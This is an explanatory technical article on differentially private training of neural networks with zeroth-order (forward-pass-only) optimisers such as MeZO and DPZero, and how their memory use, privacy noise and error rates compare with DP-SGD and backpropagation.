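# Zeroth-order optimisation for differentially private training of neural networks, and its cost compared with backpropagation

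## Why private training with backpropagation is expensive

Zeroth-order optimisation trains a neural network using only measurements of its error. Almost all networks learn instead from the gradient, a calculation of how each adjustable number in the network affects the error. Differentially private training limits what a finished network can reveal about any one record in its training data. Researchers began to combine zeroth-order optimisation with differentially private training for large language models around 2023, because private training with gradients takes a lot of memory and engineering, and a method without gradients avoids much of both.

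A neural network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the network processes an example to produce an output. Comparing that output with the desired one gives a single number, the loss, which is low when the network does well. A first-order method then computes the gradient of the loss, which has one slope per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes these slopes in a backward pass, working back from the loss through the layers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses them to change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with a new random batch of examples. A zeroth-order method leaves out the backward pass.

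Neural networks memorise training data. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that language models can reproduce sensitive examples from their training text. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset) often uses data that people would not want repeated. Differential privacy is the standard formal remedy. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a relatively mature technology, already used by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau.

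### The definition

Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, explain differential privacy with a table of hospital admissions, one row per patient, from which an analyst wants the average bill. Differential privacy requires that the answer be insensitive to the removal of any single row. A fixed calculation can meet this requirement only if its result does not depend on the data, so a private algorithm must use randomness, and the requirement then applies to the probabilities of its outputs.

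Formally, two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one of them is the other plus a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output can be an average bill or all the weights of a trained network. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. When δ = 0, the guarantee is pure ε-DP. A positive δ allows rare failures, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend setting it well below 1/n for a dataset of n records because, in the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. It would then expose δn records on average.

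ε can also be read as a limit on how well an attacker who sees the output can guess whether a particular record was in the data. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) states the guarantee as a pair of limits on the attacker's error rates, false alarms and misses. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who raises a false alarm 5% of the time can catch at most about 14% of the records that were in the data. At ε = 3 the maximum is about 95%, which is a very weak limit, though an actual attack may catch far fewer.

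Values of ε from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some authors define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

### Sensitivity, noise and repeated releases

The sensitivity of a calculation is the most its result can change when one record joins or leaves the data. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, but a sum of hospital bills has no finite sensitivity because the extra bill could be any size. The usual fix is clipping, which means capping each bill before adding them up. If the cap is $10,000, the sensitivity is also $10,000. The cap distorts the sum if many bills exceed it, but a higher cap requires more noise.

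The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise in proportion to the sensitivity. What matters is the ratio μ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For any ε, the release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula is exact. It belongs to a framework from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), and *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) has a compact statement of it.

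Training, however, uses the data thousands of times, and the privacy loss accumulates. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for staff health care and so can see how many employees are currently having cancer treatment. One such count exposes nobody, but comparing the counts from the day before and the day after a new colleague started may reveal whether that colleague is having treatment.

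The simplest rule for repeated releases is to add up the ε's and the δ's. Gaussian noise allows a much better rule, in which the ratios of sensitivity to noise standard deviation combine as μ = √(μ₁² + … + μₖ²). Suppose each release has sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation 10, so that μ = 0.1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a single release has ε ≈ 0.34. A hundred releases together have μ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which gives ε ≈ 4.4 at the same δ. Simple addition would give ε ≈ 34 and a δ a hundred times larger. Keeping the combined μ at 0.1 over a hundred releases takes ten times as much noise in each. Laplace noise, the usual choice for pure ε-DP, has to grow by a factor of a hundred, as the blog *Ted is writing things* explains.

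### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the standard private first-order method, applies all this to the gradient. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made standard for deep networks, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch. Each of the n training examples enters with probability p = B/n, so the expected batch size is B.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
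3. Clip each gradient. If its norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and move the weights against the result.

Nothing more can leak from that batch after the fourth item, because any calculation on a private output is also private as long as it does not use the data again. The new weights, and anything else the optimiser derives from the noisy sum, therefore have the same protection as the sum itself.

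Drawing each batch at random greatly reduces ε. Abadi and colleagues work out a case with p = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps. If every example took part in every step, μ would be √10,000 / 4 = 25, and ε would be above 400 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which gives no meaningful protection. But each example is used in only about 1 step in 100, and an attacker cannot tell which steps. Taking that into account, Abadi and colleagues get ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run, so some of the progress in private training has come from better accounting. The reduction from random sampling depends on the batches being drawn independently. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, although their analysis assumed independent sampling.

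The most demanding step is clipping each example's gradient separately, whereas ordinary SGD needs only the average gradient over the batch. Clipping only the average, as people usually do for other purposes such as keeping training stable, works badly for privacy. In a batch of 1,000 examples where 999 gradients are short and one is enormous, the average points roughly where the enormous one points, and clipping shortens the average without changing its direction. A single record can therefore change the clipped average by up to 2C, where C is the maximum length allowed. If the optimiser first clips each gradient to at most that length, one record changes the sum by at most C and the average by at most C/1,000. Clipping the average would require 2,000 times as much noise for the same protection.

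A second complaint about DP-SGD is that it adds noise to every coordinate. With d trained parameters, the noise vector has length about σC√d, so larger models get more noise at each step. Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained models still gave better results than smaller ones when fine-tuned at the same ε and δ, although many researchers had blamed this noise for the poor performance of large private models. The memory and time that private gradients require are a stronger objection to them than the length of the noise vector.

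### What backpropagation keeps in memory

During ordinary training, the processor's memory holds the weights, the gradient, the optimiser's own records and the activations, which are the intermediate outputs of the layers. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (Sohoni, Aberger et al., 2019) counts the gradient together with the optimiser's records. SGD with momentum stores one extra number per weight, a running summary of past gradients. Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, stores two, so its records and the gradient together take up three times as much memory as the weights.

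Activations take up memory because backpropagation needs them to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A linear layer, for example, multiplies an input vector a by a matrix of weights. The slope for the weight that joins input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, where g is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The forward pass produces a, but g isn't available until the backward pass reaches the layer, so a has to stay in memory until then. The same is true of most other layers, for every example in the batch and, in a language model, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A run that uses only forward passes can discard each layer's output as soon as later layers have finished with it.

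The gradient normally takes the same space whatever the batch size, because the backward pass sums the examples' contributions inside one large matrix multiplication and never forms them separately. A direct implementation of DP-SGD has to form a separate gradient for each example, so the number of stored values is the batch size times the number of trained parameters, as *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) notes. For a billion trained parameters at two bytes each, one gradient occupies 2 gigabytes, and the gradients for a batch of 64 alone occupy 128 gigabytes.

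Training software can avoid holding every example's gradient in memory at once by processing examples one at a time, clipping each gradient and adding it to a running sum before discarding it. This is slow because graphics processors get their speed from working on many examples at once. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) attributes the extreme slowness of the private training software of its day to this loss of parallelism.

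### Ghost clipping, checkpointing and LoRA

Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient. Once the optimiser has the lengths, it can multiply each example's loss by the smaller of 1 and C/length, where C is the clipping threshold, and an ordinary backward pass on the reweighted losses then gives the sum of the clipped gradients. Ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues introduced for language models, computes the lengths without storing each example's gradient. If a linear layer sees one input vector a per example, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the length of the weight gradient is the length of a times the length of g. A text of T tokens has T such pairs, and the squared length is the sum of (aₛ·aₜ)(gₛ·gₜ) over all pairs of positions s and t. This requires two T-by-T tables of dot products instead of a gradient the size of the weight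 matrix. The squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of the squared lengths for all layers.

Ghost clipping needs two backward passes, one to find the gradient lengths and one to compute the update. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost*, reduced this overhead with a technique called book-keeping. The tables are harder to eliminate because they grow with the square of the text length. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, they become larger than the gradient they replace at about 2,900 tokens. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, regard this as prohibitive for long texts. They propose estimating the lengths by random projection, with a new privacy analysis to cover the estimation error. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private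 Settings* (2026) points out that ghost clipping also assumes the squared length is the sum of the layers' separate contributions. This assumption fails when two layers share weights, as the input and output layers of some language models do, because the squared length then has a cross term.

Activation checkpointing reduces a different part of the memory use. The forward pass saves the activations of only some layers, and the backward pass recomputes the rest when it reaches them. The gradient is the same, so the only drawback is that training takes longer.

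LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing the original weights and training pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The gradient, the optimiser's records and any per-example gradients all shrink by a factor of 256. Yu, Naik and colleagues showed in *Differentially private fine-tuning of language models* that private versions of such methods could outperform earlier private algorithms. Most of the activations must still be stored, though, because the backward pass has to go through the frozen layers to reach the trained ones.

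### A loss is one number

With all of these in place, private first-order training still needs a backward pass, and it still has to store or recompute activations. The forward pass alone produces a loss for each example, which is a single number. Clipping that number takes one comparison, and hiding the sum of the clipped numbers takes one draw of noise, however many parameters the model has. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) both build private fine-tuning methods on this. Their methods move the weights along a random direction chosen independently of the data, and use the private examples only to set the size and sign of the step. One number gives far less information than a gradient with a billion entries, so these methods need many more steps.

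## Training a network with two forward passes per step

Zeroth-order methods shift all the weights together along one random direction, and the usual version needs two forward passes per step. The most direct way to estimate a gradient from losses alone is to change one weight at a time and record how the loss changes, but with d trained weights this takes d + 1 forward passes per step, which is infeasible when d is a billion.

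### The two-point estimate

Let L(θ) be the loss on the current batch when the network has weights θ. Let u be a random vector with one entry per weight, and let λ be a small number, the perturbation scale. The two-point estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = ((L(θ + λu) − L(θ − λu)) / 2λ) · u.

The fraction is a single number, roughly the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector with one entry per weight, which the optimiser uses in place of the gradient. The entries of u are usually independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Random signs also work, as does a random point on a sphere of radius √d, which Zhang and colleagues use in DPZero.

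For small λ, the estimate equals the true gradient g on average. A Taylor expansion gives

L(θ ± λu) ≈ L(θ) ± λ(u·g) + (λ²/2) · uᵀ∇²L(θ)u.

The first and last terms are the same for both signs, so subtracting cancels them and the fraction is approximately u·g. Entry i of the estimate is therefore about uᵢ(u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + …). The product uᵢuⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, so on average only gᵢ remains. When λ is larger, the estimate still averages to the exact gradient, but of a slightly different function. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, describe this function as a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss over random shifts of scale λ.

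The squared length of an individual estimate ĝ is on average d times that of the gradient when u is drawn from the sphere, and d + 2 times when u has normal entries. Since ĝ is u multiplied by u·g, its squared length is (u·g)² times that of u. On the sphere, the squared length of u is always d, and (u·g)² averages ‖g‖². In a billion dimensions, a typical u is also within a few thousandths of a degree of being perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging over K independent directions reduces the factor from d to (d + K − 1)/K, but it takes 2K forward passes, and no practical K brings the factor near 1.

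For example, the two-weight loss L = a² + 3b² equals 7 at a = 2, b = 1, where its gradient is (4, 6). With λ = 0.1 and u = (1, −1), the two forward passes give losses of 6.84 at (2.1, 0.9) and 7.24 at (1.9, 1.1). The difference is −0.4. Dividing it by 2λ = 0.2 gives −2, and multiplying by u gives the gradient estimate (−2, 2). The table compares a step of size 0.05 in the direction opposite to this estimate with the two alternatives.

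| Direction | Estimate | New weights | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, −1) | (−2, 2) | (2.1, 0.9) | 6.84 |
| u = (1, 1) | (10, 10) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.00 |
| True gradient | (4, 6) | (1.8, 0.7) | 4.71 |

With the first direction, a moves away from its best value of 0, though the loss still falls a little. The second direction happens to lower the loss more than the gradient does. Reversing u leaves the estimate unchanged because the loss difference changes sign too, so these two rows cover all four combinations of signs. The average of the two estimates is (4, 6), which is exactly the gradient. Their squared lengths are 8 and 200, which average 104, twice the gradient's 52.

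### MeZO

A simple implementation has to keep u in memory between the two forward passes and the update. Since u is as large as the model, this doubles the memory needed for inference, that is, for just running the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, avoided this with MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. It relies on the fact that a computer's random numbers are reproducible: a generator that restarts from the same seed produces the same sequence. One step goes like this:

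1. Draw a batch and a random seed.
2. Start the generator from the seed, and add λ times each random number to the corresponding weight, overwriting the old weight. Run a forward pass and record the loss.
3. Restart the generator from the same seed and subtract 2λ times each number, which moves the weights to θ − λu. Run a second forward pass and record the loss.
4. Restart again and add λu, which returns the weights to θ.
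5. Divide the difference of the losses by 2λ. Restart once more, and subtract the learning rate times this result times each random number from the corresponding weight.

The procedure generates u four times per step and never stores all of it at once. MeZO needs only enough memory for inference, plus a seed and a few numbers. In practice, Malladi and colleagues shift a whole weight matrix at a time for speed, which takes extra memory equal to the size of the largest matrix, or 0.86 GB for a 66-billion-parameter model.

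The seed and one number per step are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original, without the training data. For 20,000 steps, at two bytes per number, the numbers take up 40 kilobytes. They contain all the information that the updates take from the data.

Malladi and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs only one forward pass per step, because it compares each loss with the loss from the previous step. It did much worse for the same number of forward passes. On TREC, a question-classification task, it reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the two-point estimate.

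The main results of "Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" surprised people who knew the theory. The paper compares 20,000 steps of MeZO with 625 steps of Adam with backpropagation for fine-tuning OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 training examples per task. MeZO, or a variant that trained only small added components, beat Adam or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. It did badly on some of the others. For example, on CB, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, the best variant reached 69.6% and Adam 83.9%. For RoBERTa-large, an older model with 350 million parameters, the paper compares 100,000 steps of MeZO with 1,000 of Adam.

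### Why theory predicts far more steps

Those ratios, 32 and 100, are large, but classical theory predicts a ratio of about d, which is 13 billion for OPT-13B and 350 million for RoBERTa-large. Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most ℓ in every direction, and ignore the randomness of the batch. A step of −ηĝ, where η is the learning rate, then changes the loss by at most

−η(g·ĝ) + (ℓ/2)η²‖ĝ‖².

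The first term is the progress, and the second is the possible harm from overshooting. For gradient descent, ĝ is g, so the best learning rate is 1/ℓ and the loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). With the two-point estimate, the first term is the same on average but the second is d times larger. The best learning rate is therefore d times smaller, and so is the guaranteed progress per step. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that no zeroth-order method can avoid this dependence on d unless the problem has extra structure.

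The extra structure that Malladi and colleagues propose is low effective rank. The calculation above assumes the maximum curvature ℓ in every direction, whereas a real loss may curve sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. A long step in a flat direction does no harm. Let H be a matrix that bounds the curvature near the current weights, with largest eigenvalue ℓ. The effective rank r is the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by ℓ. With normal entries in u, the overshooting term averages at most

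(ℓ/2)η²(r + 2)‖g‖²,

so the slowdown is about r + 2, whatever the number of weights.

In the two-weight example, the curvatures are 2 and 6, so r = 8/6 ≈ 1.3. Zhang and colleagues give a more informative example, in which the eigenvalues are ℓ, ℓ/2, ℓ/3 and so on. No direction is completely flat, yet r grows only with the logarithm of d. For a billion weights, r is about 21.

It is harder to establish whether large language models have a low r. Malladi and colleagues did not measure it, because the calculation requires too much computation at that scale. They relied on studies of other networks, in which most eigenvalues of the curvature matrix are close to zero, and on work showing that fine-tuning can succeed inside a very small subspace, of about 200 dimensions for RoBERTa. The second finding offers only limited support, because a good solution may exist in 200 dimensions even if the loss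 curves sharply in many others, and a random u shifts the weights in all of them.

Their own experiments are better evidence. MeZO was no faster with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, than when training the whole model. If d determined the speed, LoRA should have been much faster. Learning rates support the same conclusion. In *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) searched for the best learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for backpropagation, and between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for MeZO with five directions per step. MeZO's range is a thousand times lower, whereas the classical argument would require a more than billionfold reduction for the 7-billion-parameter model in their tests. The comparison is rough because they used a smaller model for backpropagation.

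### Pretraining and prompts

The argument for low effective rank applies to a model that is already close to solving the task. Formally, Malladi and colleagues assume that earlier training included many steps on the fine-tuning objective. Pretraining on general text does not include these steps, but a prompt can bring the two objectives close together. For example, to classify a film review, they append the words "It was" and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible" as the next word, because the model learned to predict missing words in pretraining. Without a prompt, the model has to learn an arbitrary mapping from reviews to labels.

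Without a prompt, MeZO does little better than guessing. In a test on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, removing the prompt lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2 (two classes, positive and negative reviews), from 65.1% to 34.8% on SNLI (three classes) and from 66.7% to 19.5% on TREC (six classes). The scores were this low even though Malladi and colleagues tried an additional learning rate for the runs without a prompt.

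Newer methods also depend on prompts. In *Position*, a paper arguing that zeroth-order training deserves more attention, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with MeZO and three successors, with and without prompts. Without prompts, most of the methods lost a lot of accuracy and their ranking changed. Gradient-based fine-tuning does not need prompts in this way. Liu and colleagues conclude that published scores partly measure how much easier the prompt makes the task, and they want researchers to report results for both settings. The losses fit the effective-rank explanation if removing the prompt raises r, but that is a guess because Malladi and colleagues did not measure r.

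*Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes zeroth-order methods as generally considered impractical for training from scratch, and Liu and colleagues note that most attempts use small networks. However, the review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) mentions results competitive with backpropagation for ResNets, a family of image classifiers, on the small images of CIFAR-10. These results do not show that MeZO's plain two-point estimate could train a language model from random weights.

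### Progress since MeZO

Much of the later work tries to make more progress with each step. Malladi and colleagues gained little from using more directions. With the number of forward passes fixed at 10,000, going from 1 direction per step to 16 raised accuracy on SST-2 from 89.6% to 90.4% and lowered it on TREC from 66.7% to 62.8%, and both changes are within the noise. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, report better results from combining many directions, large batches and far fewer steps. In their tests on Qwen3 and OPT models, this combination beat MeZO with less computation.

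Choosing better directions seems to matter more. Drawing u from a lower-dimensional subspace makes the estimate much less noisy, but on average the estimate recovers only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, so the gain depends on how large that part is. *StructZO* (Yang, Li and Lin, 2026) chooses the subspace from the activations. Every term of a linear layer's gradient contains one of the layer's input vectors, so directions in which the inputs vary a lot are likely to contain much of the gradient, and the optimiser can find these directions with a forward pass. At each step, StructZO estimates the gradient from 100 directions in this subspace, comparing each shifted loss with the unshifted one, and then evens out the strength of the update across its main directions.

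Yang and colleagues gave StructZO 400 steps and MeZO 20,000, so each used about 40,000 forward passes. On Llama-3.1-8B, MeZO averaged 75.9 over nine tasks, StructZO 82.9 and Adam with backpropagation 84.1. The table shows five of the tasks and includes LOZO, the best of the earlier zeroth-order methods, which uses random low-rank directions.

| Task | LOZO | StructZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 70.7 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
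| CB (similar, very small dataset) | 73.2 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 80.2 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 58.7 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| DROP (questions needing arithmetic) | 62.7 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 76.3 | 82.9 | 84.1 |

A third of StructZO's improvement over LOZO comes from the CB task alone. On RTE, BoolQ and WiC, StructZO is three to four points behind Adam. When Yang and colleagues replaced the activation-based subspace with a random one and left everything else unchanged, the average score fell to 76.0, almost the same as MeZO's. Using a hundred directions per step did not help on Llama without good directions.

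Borrowing Adam's other main feature, a separate step size for each weight, has had mixed results. Adam sets these step sizes from the typical squared size of each gradient entry. Dbouk and colleagues show that for a two-point estimate with K directions, the average squared size of entry i is about

(‖g‖² + gᵢ²)/K + gᵢ².

In a large model, ‖g‖²/K is far bigger than the other terms and is the same for every weight, so Adam has no differences between weights to adapt to. In their LoRA experiments, plain zeroth-order SGD with a well-chosen learning rate scored about the same as the Adam version (82.7 against 83.2 for Qwen3-8B on SQuAD, a question-answering task), but it was more sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. Keeping one running average for the whole model gave nearly the same robustness as Adam with almost no extra memory. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SubZero+*, report gains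 from Adam, but they run it inside a small random subspace, where ‖g‖²/K dominates the individual entries less. They say this significantly narrows the gap to first-order methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

*GRZO* (2026) changes the gradient estimate by giving each example in the batch its own direction, and still uses only two forward passes. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, run training on software built for serving models. A complete step on Qwen3-14B takes only 1.16% longer than the equivalent inference.

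Backpropagation generally remains more accurate than zeroth-order optimisation when both train the same model. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) reports this for Llama-3.2-1B even with a learned zeroth-order optimiser, although the gap is modest in most settings. Zeroth-order optimisation can be more accurate when memory is the limit. Katti and colleagues reached 82.0% on BoolQ by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B with MeZO in 12.5 GB of memory, against 78.2% for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B with backpropagation in 24 GB. Some of that advantage probably comes from the larger model's pretraining.

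Easy benchmarks may make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. In experiments by Dbouk and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning and 93.7% afterwards, so the task hardly tests an optimiser. SQuAD is more informative, since fine-tuning raised the score from 31.5 to 82.7. Yang and colleagues trained on at most about 1,000 examples per task and left long texts and more complex generation to future work.

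Some of this progress does not carry over to private training. StructZO computes its subspace from the training examples, so the directions could reveal information about them and would also need protection. GRZO ties each loss difference to a separate direction, so noise can no longer hide one example's contribution to a sum over the batch.

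## Making the update private by adding noise to one number

The most direct way to make zeroth-order training private is to replace the gradient in DP-SGD with the two-point estimate. The optimiser computes an estimate for each example, clips it to a length of at most C, sums the results and adds noise to every coordinate of the sum. Zhang and colleagues analyse this method as DPGD-0th, and Oh, Zhang and colleagues present it as their first attempt in *Private Fine-tuning of LLMs without Backpropagation*. The method is private, but the bound on its error grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of trained weights. The bound for private training with gradients grows only as d^(1/2), so with a million weights the two growth terms differ by a factor of a million.

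### Where the d^(3/2) comes from

Here fᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, and L is now the Lipschitz constant instead of the loss function. Moving the weights a distance x changes any fᵢ by at most Lx, so no example's gradient is longer than L. Since u has length √d, the points θ + λu and θ − λu are 2λ√d apart. The loss difference is therefore at most 2λL√d, and dividing it by 2λ leaves at most L√d. Multiplying by u adds another factor of √d, so the estimate for a single example can be as long as Ld.

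Proofs about private training usually set C high enough that clipping never happens, because clipping distorts the update in ways that are hard to analyse. C = L is enough for gradients, but DPGD-0th requires C = Ld. The noise in each coordinate of the sum then has standard deviation σLd, so the full d-dimensional noise vector has length about σLd^(3/2).

The effect on training follows from the overshooting calculation for non-private steps. Suppose each step uses all n examples, and let N be the length of the noise after averaging over them. With learning rate η and maximum curvature ℓ, the noise adds about (ℓ/2)η²N² to the loss at every step. Summing over T steps and dividing by ηT gives a bound on the average squared length of the gradient during the run. Up to constants, the bound is

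(F₀ − F\*)/(ηT) + ℓηN²,

where F₀ is the average loss at the start and F\* is the lowest possible. In DPGD-0th, N = σC√d/n. For a fixed privacy guarantee, σ has to grow in proportion to √T/ε, so the second term is proportional to ηT · C²d/(n²ε²). Both terms now depend on the learning rate and the number of steps only through the product ηT. A longer run reduces the first term and increases the second, and the best choice makes them equal. The error is then proportional to C√d/(nε), which is Ld^(3/2)/(nε) when C = Ld.

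Zhang and colleagues trace the dependence on d to three sources: the length of the estimate, the clipping threshold and the noise in every coordinate. In this calculation, the threshold and the noise determine the final error. The length of the estimate limits η to about 1/(ℓd), as it does without privacy, but taking more steps can make up for this.

Even when the curvature has a low effective rank r, the error grows in proportion to the number of weights, d. Noise does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the noise term is multiplied by r/d. But C is still Ld, so the error is proportional to Ld√r/(nε).

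### The two changes that make DPZero

DPZero adds the noise earlier. Within a step, every example's estimate is a multiple of the same vector u, and the optimiser draws u without looking at the data. Only the multiplier depends on private examples. It is therefore enough to clip the multipliers, add noise to their average and then multiply by u:

θ ← θ − η · [ (1/n) Σᵢ clip( (fᵢ(θ + λu) − fᵢ(θ − λu)) / 2λ ) + z ] · u.

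Here clip limits each fraction to the range from −C to C, and z is a single random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC/n. The multiplication by u comes after the noise is added, so it acts on an already private number and reveals nothing more about the training data.

The privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker knows u exactly, because the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not use the randomness of u and applies to any direction chosen independently of the data. The noise has to provide all the protection. Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025) prove in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* that random directions alone do not guarantee privacy.

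This change alone shortens the noise vector by a factor of √d. The multiplier is at most L√d, so a clipping threshold of L√d still leaves every multiplier unchanged. Noise with standard deviation σL√d, multiplied by a vector of length √d, has a length of about σLd instead of σLd^(3/2).

The other change is a much lower threshold. The multiplier approaches L√d only when u points almost exactly along an example's gradient, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction almost never does. Let g be the gradient of fᵢ. Since (u·g)² averages ‖g‖², a typical multiplier is no larger than L. More exactly, Zhang and colleagues show that

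|fᵢ(θ + λu) − fᵢ(θ − λu)| / 2λ ≤ |u·g| + ℓλd/2,

and that for u drawn from the sphere of radius √d,

Pr( |u·g| ≥ C ) ≤ 2√(2π) · exp(−C²/8L²).

The last term of the first inequality allows for curvature, and a small enough λ makes it negligible. The second inequality holds because a function that changes slowly over a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average almost everywhere. For a random unit vector, the component along g deviates from its average of zero by more than γ with probability at most 2√(2π) · exp(−dγ²/8). Scaling the vector to length √d turns a deviation of γ into one of γ√d, so the bound on the probability of a deviation of a given size does not depend on d.

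Suppose a run has 1,000 examples and 10,000 steps, or ten million loss differences. With C = 13.4L, the chance that the gradient term exceeds C in any of them is below 1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, the worst-case threshold would be about 114,000L. The inequality is also loose. In so many dimensions u·g is very nearly normal, so a threshold of about 6.1L would also keep the chance below 1%.

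The full proof needs the probability of clipping to be below 1%, because it allows for damage proportional to d in the rare cases where clipping happens. To make clipping rare enough to offset that damage, the threshold has to increase with the square root of log d. With a million weights and C = 13.4L, the noise vector has a length of about 13,400σL, compared with a billion σL in DPGD-0th.

### The error rates

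The table shows how the rate for each of these methods, and for DP-GD, depends on d and r. DP-GD is DP-SGD with all n examples in every batch. Each rate bounds the squared length of the gradient and also contains the factor √log(1/δ)/(nε).

| Method | What receives noise | Threshold C in the theory | Error in general | Error with effective rank r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGD-0th | every coordinate | Ld, on the estimate's norm | d√d | d√r |
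| DPZero | one number | about L√(log d), on the loss difference divided by 2λ | (log d)√d | (log d)√r |
| DP-GD | every coordinate | L, on the gradient's norm | √d | √r |

Apart from the logarithm, DPZero only matches DP-GD, even though it adds noise to one number instead of d. DPZero multiplies the noisy number by u, which spreads the noise over all the weights. The harm from this noise depends on uᵀHu, where H is the matrix that bounds the curvature. On average, uᵀHu equals the trace of H, and independent noise in every coordinate gives the same average.

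Tang and colleagues expected noise in a single dimension to do less damage than the noise in DP-SGD. This is partly true for a single step. The same factor of √d lengthens both the noise and the estimate it is added to, so privacy adds relatively little error to an update that is already very imprecise. The advantage disappears over a whole run, because imprecise updates require more steps, and the noise in each step must grow with the number of steps.

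According to Zhang and colleagues, DPZero needs about r times as many steps as DP-GD. DPZero has to use a learning rate of about 1/(ℓr), whereas DP-GD can use about 1/ℓ, so DPZero needs more steps to reach the same ηT. The final error depends only on that product, so it stays the same. Zhang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning experiments as consistent with this, since DPZero took 10,000 steps and the private first-order methods took 1,000. However, they fixed both numbers in advance, so the ratio of 10 does not measure r.

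Equal rates do not guarantee equal accuracy either. Bao, Jiang and colleagues write that models trained with DPZero still perform worse than those trained with existing methods.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for DPZero requires every fᵢ to have Lipschitz constant L and curvature at most ℓ. The average loss must be twice differentiable and stay within fixed limits during training, and H, which has effective rank r, must bound the average loss's curvature everywhere. Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the squared gradient at a randomly chosen step of the run. A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat at that point, which does not imply that the loss is low.

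Zhang and colleagues bound the loss itself by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. DPZero reduces this gap to order r/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, while DPGD-0th leaves a gap d² times larger. The number of steps DPZero needs is about r times a factor that measures how unevenly the loss curves.

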